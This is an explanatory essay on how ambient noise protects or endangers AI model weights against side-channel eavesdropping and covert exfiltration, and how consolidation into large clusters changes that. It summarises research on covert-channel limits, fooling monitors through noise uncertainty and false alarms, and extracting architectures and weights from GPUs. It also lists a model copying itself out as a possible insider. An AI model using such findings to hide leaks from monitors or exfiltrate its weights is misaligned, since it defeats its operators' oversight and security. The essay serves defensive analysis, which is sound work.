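# Ambient noise as an unplanned defense of AI systems, and what happens to it when compute is consolidated

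## What counts as an unplanned defense, and what consolidation changes

In computer security, ambient noise is activity or interference that makes a signal harder to pick out but that nobody added for security. Examples include the radio clutter around a rack of machines, the work of other customers on a shared server, and the bulk of ordinary traffic on a network line. When such noise happens to keep information secret, it acts as an unplanned defense, meaning a protection that nobody designed, measured or maintained.

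AI companies are moving work out of mixed, shared facilities and into very large clusters that serve one operator or one job. This consolidation changes how much noise surrounds an AI model and where that noise falls. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need protection because anyone who copies them has the model. It isn't obvious whether consolidation makes this theft harder or easier for outsiders, insiders, or models that might try to copy themselves out, because noise can hide secrets from a thief but can also make the theft harder for the owner to detect.

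### The hum of the fans

In a conventional office building, for example, the ventilation fans run all day, and their hum covers part of what people say at the next desk, though nobody installed the fans for that purpose.

In *Acoustical Evaluation of Six 'Green' Office Buildings*, Hodgson measured sound at 20 to 25 places in each building. When the buildings were empty, background noise rated 35 to 42 on the noise-criterion scale (higher is louder) in spaces with fan ventilation and 26 to 34 in spaces with natural ventilation. Hodgson also calculated how well a person in one open cubicle would understand casual talk in the next, using an index on which a score under 0.2 counts as acceptable privacy. Spaces with fans scored 0.3 to 0.6, and naturally ventilated spaces scored 0.7 to 0.8, which Hodgson classes as no privacy.

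The fans do not explain all of the difference, since the quieter spaces also had more sound-absorbing material, which cuts echo and makes speech clearer. The protection was never good, because at 0.3 a neighbor can still follow some of a conversation. The designers knew that a building without forced air might lack speech privacy, but none of them had set a numerical target for its acoustics. Efficient heating and cooling systems also tend to run more quietly than wasteful ones, according to Scientific American's *It's not so easy being in a green building*, so a building could lose its protective noise as a side effect of saving energy.

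The remedy is to add noise back deliberately. Hodgson suggests that some buildings consider this, and the US General Services Administration (GSA), which houses federal agencies, recommends it more broadly. GSA's guide to office acoustics, *Sound Matters* (2011), describes most modern open offices as "simply too quiet" and calls for sound-masking systems that staff can tune to each area. Once somebody has chosen, tuned and checked the noise, it is a planned defense, even if it sounds exactly like the old fans.

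### How secrets leave a computer

Exfiltration means moving protected data out of the place where it is meant to stay. Egress is all data that leaves a facility through its network connections, and most of it is legitimate, such as a chatbot's replies to users. Someone who steals weights over the network has to send them out as part of this traffic, while someone who carries them out on a storage drive avoids it.

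Secrets can also leak without anyone sending them. A chip draws slightly more power for some operations than for others, takes slightly longer on some inputs, and gives off faint radio waves as it works. Any of these unintended effects is a side channel if an observer can learn something secret from it. The observer may be outside the building or a tenant, one of several customers whose programs run on the same physical machines.

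A covert channel needs a cooperating sender inside the system. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *covert channel* as one that lets two cooperating parties pass information in violation of the system's security policy, but without exceeding their access rights. The sender may therefore be allowed to handle the data, but violates the policy by passing it on through a path that was never meant for communication.

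### Noise at the eavesdropper and noise at the monitor

Engineers measure how well a signal stands out by its signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise around it. Noise protects a secret when it hides the secret from an eavesdropper, an outside party trying to read it from emissions, timing or traffic. But noise also protects a thief when it hides the theft from the owner's monitor, the system for noticing that data is leaving.

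The same noise can protect a system and hide an attack on it. Suppose a data center serves many users over one line. An outsider who records the encrypted traffic to learn about one customer's requests has to separate them from everyone else's. The operator has to search the same traffic for stolen weights, and a slow leak may look like one more busy customer. Halving the traffic would make both jobs easier. Similarly, the fans in the office mask both a private conversation about salaries and an employee reading a client list down the phone.

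Noise in a covert channel both helps and hurts the system's owner. It makes the message harder for the thief's accomplice to recover, but much the same noise makes the message harder for the owner's monitor to notice. The accomplice has an advantage because he knows what to look for, and the owner generally does not. One can therefore infer very little about a facility's security from its overall noise level without knowing whom the noise hinders.

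### Where the noise comes from, and whom it stops or helps

Three sources of noise matter for AI systems. The first is electromagnetic clutter from power supplies, cables and neighboring machines all radiating at once, which mostly affects someone trying to pick up one chip's emissions. The second is shared hardware, where programs compete for the same memory and processors, so a tenant timing a neighbor's activity also picks up everyone else's. The third is traffic volume, the amount of data crossing a network, which affects both outside observers and the operator's own monitor.

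| Party | Position | Noise in its way | Noise that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside listener | Near the building, or on its network or power lines | Electromagnetic clutter, other users' traffic | Hardly needs any, since listening leaves few marks |
| Another tenant | On the same physical machine | Other programs on the shared hardware | The same programs, which make odd behavior look ordinary |
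| Human insider | Inside, with legitimate access | Almost none, if the job includes access to the weights | Ordinary large data transfers |
| Compromised server | Inside, under an outsider's control | Noise on any covert path out | Ordinary egress |
| Model acting on its own | Inside, on the chips that hold its weights | Access limits, then noise on any covert path out | The volume of its own legitimate output |

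Noise can defeat the outside listener and the other tenant because they lack the secret and have to infer it. An insider with access to the weights has nothing to infer, so noise mainly helps hide what that person is doing. The same is true of a server under hostile control once it can read the files. A model acting on its own is a less clear case, because it runs on hardware that holds its weights but may have no permission to read them as data. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) treat AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some autonomy, as insiders alongside employees, contractors and administrators.

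Some of these parties would welcome instructions, so this section omits procedures. It covers only what researchers measured and concluded in published work.

### The layout of an AI data center

Guo and Tomlinson wrote their analysis for NIST, which released it as an initial public draft in July 2026 and took comments until late September. They divide an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI arithmetic. The storage zone keeps the training data and the models. The access zone connects the facility to the outside world, and the management zone handles configuration, logging and anomaly detection.

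Much of the difference between such a place and a mixed facility is in the computing zone. Fast links join the accelerators within a rack and another network joins the racks, so tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. During training, the accelerators compute in parallel and frequently exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights should change. These exchanges produce bursts of traffic inside the building. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the coupling is tight enough for one failed node to set off a cascade and halt a run of several weeks.

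This work is also very repetitive. A training run repeats the same cycle of computing, exchanging and updating. When the finished model serves users, the chips must often reload its weights from memory to produce each token (a word or fragment of a word), so the same weights pass between memory and processor many times. On a general-purpose server, another customer's unrelated job might run in between. Repetition helps an eavesdropper, who can learn things from many recordings of the same event that a single recording would not reveal.

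Data can leave by only a few routes, and the operator knows them all. User requests arrive at an AI gateway, which routes them to suitable servers, and bulk data goes through a data transfer node. Guo and Tomlinson call the gateway a "critical security chokepoint" and note that some high-security sites can limit the rate at which data leaves. Such a limit matters especially for model weights, because those of a frontier model are large.

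The number of sensors also grows. Operators often log both requests and responses. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor for remote maintenance that reports temperature, power draw and fan speed. These readings give the operator a clearer view of the machines than any outside listener is likely to get, and an intruder who took over the controllers would have the same view.

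### More value at one address

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

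Not every AI data center is like this. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000 and total 15.7 gigawatts. But by Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. A thief who gets into one of the largest sites may find more worth taking than in several smaller ones combined, and the owner has more reason to pay for guards.

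Even after compute is consolidated, a data center can involve more than one party. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI data centers as serving multiple tenants, with accelerators sometimes divided into fractions to keep them busy. A site with one user can still involve two companies. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. In that arrangement, no other tenant's programs run on the hardware, but the owner's staff may still have access to the building and its equipment.

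Some training jobs also outgrow a single building. Microsoft connects distant data centers over dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together. Guo and Tomlinson use this example to point out that long-distance links give attackers something new to intercept. One operator may control the whole job even though its traffic travels far outside the data centers.

Noise at the monitor also remains after the tenants are gone. Guo and Tomlinson report that at this density, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the complexity and speed of the system make real-time anomaly detection very hard. A cluster with a single job has fewer unrelated programs to confuse its owner, but it still has frequent faults and restarts, any of which may look suspicious for harmless reasons.

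### Why nobody notices when the noise goes

Accidental protections, unlike locks, have no owner or maintenance schedule, and no one can be counted on to notice when they fail. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), a study of personal privacy, the legal scholar Harry Surden calls them latent structural constraints, meaning difficulties that arise from the physical and technological state of the world and happen to prevent unwanted conduct. A fence is an explicit constraint, because somebody built it to keep people out. A latent constraint keeps the contents of a closed bag private, because onlookers cannot see through the bag from a distance, and so no law has to forbid them to try.

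Policymakers easily overlook such constraints, and a new technology can remove one suddenly. Surden observes that the interests they protect often enter public debate only after they have eroded. These constraints also block harmless and even useful conduct along with the harmful. In a data center, for example, traffic makes both eavesdropping and monitoring harder.

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a loss of this kind caused by consolidation itself. The question was whether the FBI had to release a man's rap sheet, a compilation of his criminal history, when the events in it were already matters of public record. The Court rejected the requesters' argument that his privacy interest was close to zero. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search might turn up in courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerized summary in one clearinghouse.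 The "practical obscurity" of the scattered records had protected him, though nobody had designed it. Gathering the records in one place removed the work of searching for them without making any single fact less secret.

The analogy with AI is limited because a rap sheet in a central file is easier to find, whereas weights in a dedicated cluster may be easier to guard. But the protection disappears in a similar way. Companies build large clusters for speed and scale, much as Hodgson's designers left out fans to save energy, and the noise changes as a side effect. An operator leaving a shared facility can list the locks and access rules it needs to replace, but it is unlikely to list the neighbors' activity. If no instrument measured that activity before the move, no alarm will be triggered by its absence.

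An operator that has never measured how much its ordinary traffic varies also cannot say how large a leak its own monitor would miss, in either the old facility or the new one.

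## What theory says noise can and cannot protect

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on a similar problem decades before there were model weights to steal. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run any program so that it can send information only to the customer who called it. Leaks are harder for the customer to detect than errors, because errors show up in the program's output and a leak generally leaves no sign.

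Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a program can leak a customer's data to the program's owner. Some use storage that the operating system maintains, such as a file that the program can write and the owner can read later. Legitimate channels carry information that the owner has to receive, such as the bill for the service, whose figures could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Lampson's example of a covert channel is the load that a program puts on a shared machine. The owner could detect a heavier load by running another program on the machine, because the load would slow that program slightly.

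This last channel is noisy, because every other user also affects the machine's speed. Lampson concluded that, with a suitable encoding, information will still get through reliably "no matter how small the effects" on performance, as long as they are not zero, though the data rate may be very low.

Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical, since even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry information. Alternatively, the customer could fix in advance what the program puts into each channel, and the operating system could enforce this by slowing the program down or creating unnecessary disk activity. Lampson expected this to add a lot of overhead. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry, which would add less. According to a lecture summary from Purdue University, Steven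 Lipner replied in 1975 that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to bring an "unreasonable performance penalty".

### How far noise slows a leak

The Shannon–Hartley theorem puts a number on Lampson's "very low" data rate:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, the highest rate at which a sender can send data with as few errors as desired. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the available frequency band, which determines how many separate pulses fit into a second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how many pulse levels a receiver can tell apart. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, converts that number of levels into bits. The simple form of the theorem assumes random noise spread evenly over the band.

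A channel with a bandwidth of one million hertz has a capacity of about 10 million bits per second when the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise. Ten times more noise reduces that to 6.7 million, a loss of only a third. But when the signal has a hundredth of the noise's power, the capacity is about 14,400 bits per second, and ten times more noise cuts it to about 1,440. Extra noise slows a weak signal roughly in proportion and a strong one much less, but no finite amount of noise brings the capacity to zero.

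A low leak rate can still be a good defense if the secret is large. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its paper *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers a case in which inspectors suspect a data center's operator of cheating on an international AI agreement. The paper calculates that copying a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, through a channel of 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. By then the model would probably be out of date.

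The same channel would carry a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second. If the operator keeps its weights encrypted, noise would do almost nothing to protect the key, though a thief would still have to get the encrypted file by some other route. A slow channel protects model weights mostly because they are large.

### Why repetition wears the noise away

A side channel has no cooperating sender, so nobody encodes the secret to survive the noise. The observer can often compensate by recording the same computation many times and averaging the recordings.

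Suppose that an operation changes a chip's radio emissions by one unit, while random noise typically pushes each reading up or down by 100 units. A single trace, or recording of the emissions during the computation, is useless. Averaging many traces leaves the signal the same but partly cancels the noise, because the noise is as likely to push a reading up as down. The average of N traces has 1/√N of the original noise. Averaging 100 traces reduces the noise to 10 units, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to one unit, equal to the signal. An observer needs 250,000 traces to make the signal five times as large as the noise.

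If the noise were 1,000 units instead of 100, the observer would need a million traces for the signal to equal the remaining noise. Ten times more noise requires a hundred times more observations. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares power, which is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a signal with one hundredth of the noise's amplitude has an SNR of 1/10,000. At that SNR, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a similar result of about 14,000 independent readings per bit, even if the sender's encoding is perfect.

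Needing a hundred times as many traces is a large obstacle for an observer if the computation happens once a day. If it happens 100 times a second, the observer collects 10,000 traces in under two minutes and a million in under three hours. Noise therefore protects a model's weights less over time, because they are reloaded constantly, whereas a user's prompt may pass through only once. An operator can also replace an encryption key every day, which forces the observer to start over, but it cannot replace a trained model's weights so easily.

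Averaging works only if the observer can line the traces up in time and the secret affects each trace in the same way. On a serving machine, the weights stay fixed but the users' inputs change constantly. Those changes add more noise to the traces, though an observer who knows the inputs can account for part of it.

The noise must also be random from one trace to the next. An observer can often remove a regular disturbance easily by other means, even though averaging traces does not shrink a steady offset. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) proposes a circuit that adds electrical noise to a chip to hide its power draw. The paper notes that an attacker can find noise at a fixed frequency in the spectrum and filter it out, so the circuit keeps changing frequency at random. Nobody varies the hum of a power supply this way, so a hall full of loud equipment at a few fixed frequencies may hide less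 than its total noise suggests.

### Masking, a planned defense that needs noise

Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have had a defense called masking, which makes averaging take far more measurements. Masking splits each secret value into several random pieces, or shares, that the chip handles separately. To hide the number 7, a chip could pick a random number from 0 to 99, such as 52, and store 55 as the second share. The two add up to 107, which wraps around to 7. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the secret is, so an observer who measures only one share learns nothing about it, even if the measurement is perfect.

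The observer has to measure all the shares and combine them, and the noise in each measurement multiplies the uncertainty in the result. As a rough rule, each extra share multiplies the number of traces needed by 1/SNR, so the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of shares. The table applies this rule to a computation that repeats 100 times a second, ignoring constant factors.

| Shares | Noise at 100 times the signal's amplitude | Noise at 10 times | Noise equal to the signal |
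|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 10,000 traces, under 2 minutes | 100 traces, 1 second | About 1 trace |
| 2 | 100 million traces, about 12 days | 10,000 traces, under 2 minutes | About 1 trace |
| 3 | 1 trillion traces, about 300 years | 1 million traces, under 3 hours | About 1 trace |

With enough noise, masking turns a modest protection into a very strong one. If there is too little noise, an observer can read every share directly and add them up, so extra shares barely help the defender. The shares must also leak independently. If a design flaw makes some part of the chip's emissions depend on two shares at once, the observer has less work to do. A chip also usually handles each share several times, and an observer can use all of those moments to average out some of the noise within a single trace.

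So even this carefully designed defense depends on a noise level that the designer may not control. In the table, moving a device with three shares to a place with a tenth of the noise amplitude shortens the attack from three centuries to an afternoon. A real move would probably make less difference, because some of the noise comes from the chip itself and moves with it. But a device tested in a busy room and then installed in a quiet one would still have a weaker defense than the test suggested.

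Masking also increases the defender's running time and memory use, often roughly with the square of the number of shares, so three shares could mean about nine times the work. That may be acceptable for a short cryptographic calculation, but it would be very expensive for a model that fills a data center.

### How much a hidden sender can pass

So far, the noise has hindered whoever wants the secret. When an insider sends data out through a covert channel, the owner also wants to know whether anyone is sending. To stay hidden, the insider may have to send much more slowly than the channel allows.

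Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, found how much more slowly. Their model has a sender, a receiver and a monitor, and random noise of constant power affects what the receiver and the monitor pick up. The monitor may raise a false alarm when nobody is sending, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. A monitor that ignores its readings and guesses has α + β = 1. The sender counts as hidden if it can keep α + β as close to 1 as it likes, even when the monitor uses its best test.

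Under these conditions the sender can pass only on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel, where one use is one opportunity to send a pulse. If the sender tries to pass more, as n grows either the monitor detects the transmission with near certainty or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. The sender and receiver must also have agreed on a long enough secret beforehand.

The reason is the same averaging that helps an eavesdropper, except that here it helps the owner. Suppose the monitor adds up all the power it receives over n uses. The noise contributes a total proportional to n, with random variation proportional to √n. The sender's total power has to stay within that variation, or the monitor will detect the excess. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula makes the number of bits proportional to the sender's power, so the length of the message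 can grow only as √n.

A sender who waits a hundred times longer thus gets only ten times as much through. If we set the constant factor to one, a million uses allow about 1,000 hidden bits and a trillion allow about a million. MIRI's 70-billion-parameter model is 560 billion bits. At a billion uses per second, leaking it within the limit would take about 10 million years, whereas leaking a 256-bit key would take less than a thousandth of a second. The constant factor in a real channel could change these times greatly, but the model would still take far longer to leak than the key.

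*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives a version of the limit in which the number of hidden bits is proportional to the noise power at the monitor divided by the noise power at the receiver. If a room's ambient noise doubles for both, the limit does not change. More noise helps the thief only if it affects the monitor more than the accomplice receiving the data, and it helps the owner only in the reverse case.

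In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) proved that the same square-root scaling extends beyond radio to a broad class of digital channels. The class excludes channels on which some mixture of non-silent symbols looks exactly like silence to the monitor. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) confirms that a sender on such a channel may be able to send hidden data at a steady rate, provided the receiver can still tell the symbols apart. The same paper finds that a steady rate is also possible if the monitor only compares its readings with a fixed threshold and the sender knows that threshold.

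A more important exception for AI companies is a sender who has permission to send. The square root law assumes that the channel normally carries no messages, which should be true of a server's power line or the air around it, but an AI service's replies are supposed to carry information. Bash and colleagues' overview also covers steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. In steganography, a sender with a complete statistical model of ordinary messages can hide an amount proportional to n, while a sender without one can safely hide only about √n log n. The square root law therefore puts no firm limit on what might leave inside a service's normal output.

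### Knowing one's own baseline

In the basic theorem, the monitor knows the normal noise power. Suppose a leak raises the average power on a line by 1%. In the noise model that Bash, Goeckel and Towsley use, the average noise power measured over n readings typically differs from the true noise power by a fraction √(2/n). After 20,000 readings this error is 1%, as large as the leak. After 500,000 readings it is 0.2%, and the leak is easy to detect.

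Now suppose the owner knows the normal noise only to within a few percent. More readings still make the total more precise, but they cannot show whether the last 1% comes from a leak or from a slightly noisier day. So the sender no longer has to get quieter over time, and the hidden amount can grow in proportion to n instead of √n. In a million uses, the sender could pass some fixed fraction of a million bits, where the earlier limit was around a thousand. Bash and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's lack of "a constant baseline of noise for comparison", and say it can happen even when the monitor knows upper and lower bounds on the noise.

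The sender still risks detection. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that a steady hidden rate is possible at a low probability of detection, but that the rate falls to zero as the sender's acceptable probability of detection falls to zero. A thief who won't accept any chance of being caught therefore gains little from the owner's uncertainty about the noise.

The owner can also learn the noise level. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) considers a monitor that starts without this knowledge but watches many periods, only some of which the sender may use. By estimating the noise from the quiet periods, the monitor can often bring the sender back to the square-root limit, even if it does not know in advance which periods are quiet.

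This remedy fails if the noise keeps changing. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, add a fourth party, a jammer that changes its transmission power at random from one period to the next and does not know whether anyone is sending a hidden message. The monitor then learns little in one period about the noise in another, and the sender can again pass an amount of information proportional to n. Sobers and colleagues proved this even for a monitor that uses the best possible detector and knows all the statistics of how the noise varies. They note that the monitor's own side might have installed the jammer for another security purpose.

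Neighbors' workloads in a shared facility may have a similar effect, because they rise and fall independently of the thief and the owner cannot predict them from yesterday's readings. When a cluster repeats one training cycle for weeks, the owner has a much better chance to learn what normal looks like, although the daily hardware failures that Guo and Tomlinson describe make even this baseline less steady. A good baseline therefore reduces the cover that noise gives a thief, even if the facility stays just as noisy.

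If a message lasts a few seconds and could come at any time of day, the monitor has to examine a whole day's noise to find it. Bash and colleagues report that this lets the sender send more information undetected than when the monitor knows the time. A record of when each machine should be idle could therefore help the owner, even without more sensitive sensors. But the owner's baseline measurements will include any leak that was already running when they were taken.

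### When most alarms are false

A monitor that can detect leaks may still be of little use if it raises too many false alarms. How serious this problem is depends on the base rate, which is the share of events it examines that are leaks. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge how likely an alarm is to be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this well-known error to computer security.

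Suppose that one session in a million is a leak. A detector catches 99% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless sessions, which sounds very good. In a million sessions, it will on average catch 0.99 leaks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(leak | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

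The numerator is the chance that a session is a leak and sets off the alarm. The denominator adds the chance that a session is harmless and sets it off. About one alarm in a thousand therefore comes from a leak. Even a detector that caught every leak would barely change this share, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless sessions.

Axelsson's example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If we count ten records as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 events will be right in about two-thirds of its alarms. If it instead raises one false alarm per 1,000 events, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real.

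*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's later journal version, also covers how people respond to false alarms. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships seemed to indicate that most people would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. By that standard, operators would soon ignore a detector that raised 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

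Consolidation could help the monitor by reducing the number of harmless events, or by making them more alike so that fewer look suspicious. The next table starts from the case of one leak in a million sessions and keeps the detection rate at 99%.

| Background | Harmless sessions per leak | False alarm rate | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and varied | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
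| A tenth as busy | 100,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| Busy but more regular | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | About 10 |
| A tenth as busy and more regular | 100,000 | 0.001% | About 1 |

About half the alarms are real only in the last row. How much a smaller background helps also depends on the number of leaks staying the same. If a company moves a tenth of its sessions to a new cluster and a tenth of the leaks go with them, the base rate and the proportion of false alarms stay the same. A larger facility with more sensors may also log many more harmless events than the old one. Axelsson expected this problem to grow as faster computers produced more data without a matching rise in intrusions.

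Regular traffic makes a leak easier to distinguish from normal variation. Suppose the data leaving a facility each hour varies around its average on a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes, and a leak adds 10 gigabytes in one hour. A detector that allows 0.1% false alarms will catch the leak only about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 gigabytes, a detector with the same false alarm rate will catch it about 97% of the time. The average amount of traffic does not affect these results, so a busy but steady line can be easier to guard than a quiet one with irregular bursts.

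Assuming a bell curve is convenient, but real traffic may have far more extreme hours than the curve predicts. If it does, an owner who tuned a detector on that assumption would see many more false alarms than expected. A thief who spread the same 10 gigabytes over many hours would also be harder to catch in any one of them. The owner would have to add up the small excesses over time, which again requires an accurate baseline. Axelsson similarly argues that calculating how well any detector can do requires a statistical model of normal background traffic.

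### What the formulas leave out

Each of these results takes the noise level as an input. Shannon–Hartley needs a value for the SNR, which has to be measured for a particular chip, receiver and distance. The square root law describes how the length of a hidden message grows with time, but the actual number of bits depends on noise levels that few facilities are likely to have measured from both their own position and the thief's. Axelsson likewise assumed the number of intrusions per day because real figures were hard to get.

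The models also assume a simple kind of randomness. In Bash, Goeckel and Towsley's theorem, each reading's noise is independent of the last and follows the same bell curve. Noise in a data hall may not fit that assumption, because it comes from switching power supplies, clocks at fixed frequencies and machines that may work independently or in step. Bash and colleagues left interference from other transmitters to future work, and noted that practical signals may contain patterns that a monitor could exploit by sampling faster than they assumed.

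Noise that is random to one party can be known to another. An operator, and perhaps an insider, can use the job schedule to predict when a training run will exchange gradients, while a stranger outside sees only bursts. An owner that generates noise deliberately can in principle subtract it from its own sensors' readings. Two halls with equally strong measured noise could therefore offer very different protection, if one is full of unrelated jobs and the other's noise comes mostly from a few power supplies that an eavesdropper can filter out.

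## Laboratory measurements of emissions from AI chips

Laboratory experiments supply some of the missing noise figures, but nearly always for one chip at a time. Researchers repeatedly run the same program on a single card, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of accelerator that does most AI work. They record the card's power draw or radio emissions and try to extract a secret from the recordings. The number of recordings they need, and the distance at which extraction fails, roughly measure how well noise protected the secret.

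The amount of information an observer wants to recover also matters. Whether a chip is training a model or serving one to users is a question with only a few possible answers. A model's architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers (the successive stages of its computation), usually fits in a short file. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model has billions of them. An observer who learns only the architecture still has to train a model to get one that works.

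### Telling what a chip is doing

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200, a data center chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because each step ends with an update of the weights, which draws power in a different pattern from the computing before it. Cutting the number of readings 256-fold hardly changed the accuracy.

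The observer in this study is an inspector, much like the one in MIRI's scenario of an international AI agreement. A chip reports its power draw through software, but an operator who controls that software could forge the report. A sensor on the power cable avoids this problem, though the inspector needs physical access and probably has to monitor the site continuously. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training runs disguised as inference. A detector prepared for such disguises caught most of them, but it was less reliable when the type of disguise was unfamiliar.

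The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, small enough for one card, and the card ran one job at a time. An inspector in a large cluster would read thousands of cards working on the same job. If the 3% error rate held at that scale, a single check of 10,000 cards would misread about 300, and the inspector would have to work out which surprising results were real.

Radio emissions can reveal a neural network's architecture from several meters away. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recorded radio emissions from five consumer graphics cards during 141,000 runs of neural networks. On 260 architectures that were new to it, their system identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings, such as size, with 94.0%. They then trained four of the reconstructed networks from scratch on the same data as the originals, and each performed within one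 percentage point of its original. They did not try to recover weights, so a thief using their method would still need the training data and the computing power to train on it.

Xiao and colleagues tested one of the cards through a concrete wall and at different distances. The wall reduced accuracy by one percentage point on the layers and by less than three on the settings. Accuracy on the layers was about 87% at five meters from the computer's case but fell to 42% at seven. The range depends on the listener's equipment, since a preliminary test with a larger antenna worked from more than 10 meters.

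They also came closer than the other studies here to testing ambient noise directly. They set up a Wi-Fi router on the available channel nearest to the frequencies they were recording and had a nearby device download data through it.

| Router's position | Accuracy on layers | Accuracy on settings |
|---|---|---|
| No router | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 2 meters from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| 1 meter from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |

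A busy router a meter away made the result somewhat worse, and moving it back another meter removed most of the effect. But the distance test suggests noise could matter much more to a listener already near the limit. In open space, a radio signal's amplitude falls by less than a third between five and seven meters, but accuracy on the layers halved over that distance. Xiao and colleagues varied distance and interference separately, so their figures don't show how much the same router would affect someone listening from six meters.

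Unfamiliar hardware or software reduced the system's accuracy more than the router did. When the system was trained on one card and tested on another of a different generation, its accuracy on the layers averaged 70.5%. Accuracy was only 67% when it was trained on networks running on one popular software library and tested on networks running on another. An AI company that writes its own software for its own chips may therefore get some accidental protection. But training on both libraries brought accuracy back to about 95%, so the protection would probably not last once an observer had examples to study.

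Xiao and colleagues suggest that an owner could hide a model's architecture by running dummy jobs on the same card, though this would slow the real job. On a shared card, another customer's job might hide it by accident, but *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers used the power and temperature readings that a data-center card, the Nvidia A40, makes available to ordinary users. They identified which family a language or vision model belonged to with over 89% accuracy on average, even while other processes were running. Because they read the card's own sensors instead of its emissions, their result may not conflict with Xiao and colleagues' suggestion. An owner can also switch these readings off, as Nvidia recommended for sensitive uses when the researchers reported the problem.

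### Copying weights at close range

Until recently, researchers had used physical side channels to recover weights only from chips that were simpler and mostly slower than GPUs. They had recovered only the model's architecture from GPUs themselves. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small Nvidia GPU boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones.

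Researchers opened a Jetson Nano and held a probe against the board while it ran an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. After ten days of recording, they recovered 9,564 parameters, or about 19 kilobytes, from the network's first two layers, using at most 20 million traces for each parameter. On the Orin Nano, which stored its weights in a more compact format, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer with a day of recording and at most 3 million traces.

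The conditions favored the researchers, who knew the network's architecture and inputs and had an identical board to practice on. When they told Nvidia about their findings, the company advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. This is hard to do for a camera on a lamp post but is normal practice in a guarded data center.

Horvath and colleagues do not expect the recording time to grow in proportion to the size of the model. For the Jetson Nano, they see no reason why deeper layers should need more traces, since the chip runs every layer each time. The computing needed to analyze the traces does grow with the model, at about six minutes per parameter, so a network of 5 million parameters would take one machine about 57 years. The work divides easily among many machines, and the researchers consider a full extraction beyond their own means but within those of a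 well-funded company or a state.

At the same speed, a 70-billion-parameter language model would take about 800,000 machine-years. Faster analysis would reduce this figure, so it should not be treated as a lasting limit. The figure reflects the model's size, which protects the weights separately from noise. Noise determines how many traces the observer needs before any weight becomes readable, and size determines how much work is left afterward. More noise in the room would lengthen the recording but add little to the work of analyzing each parameter, apart from the extra data to process.

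### Noise inside the chip

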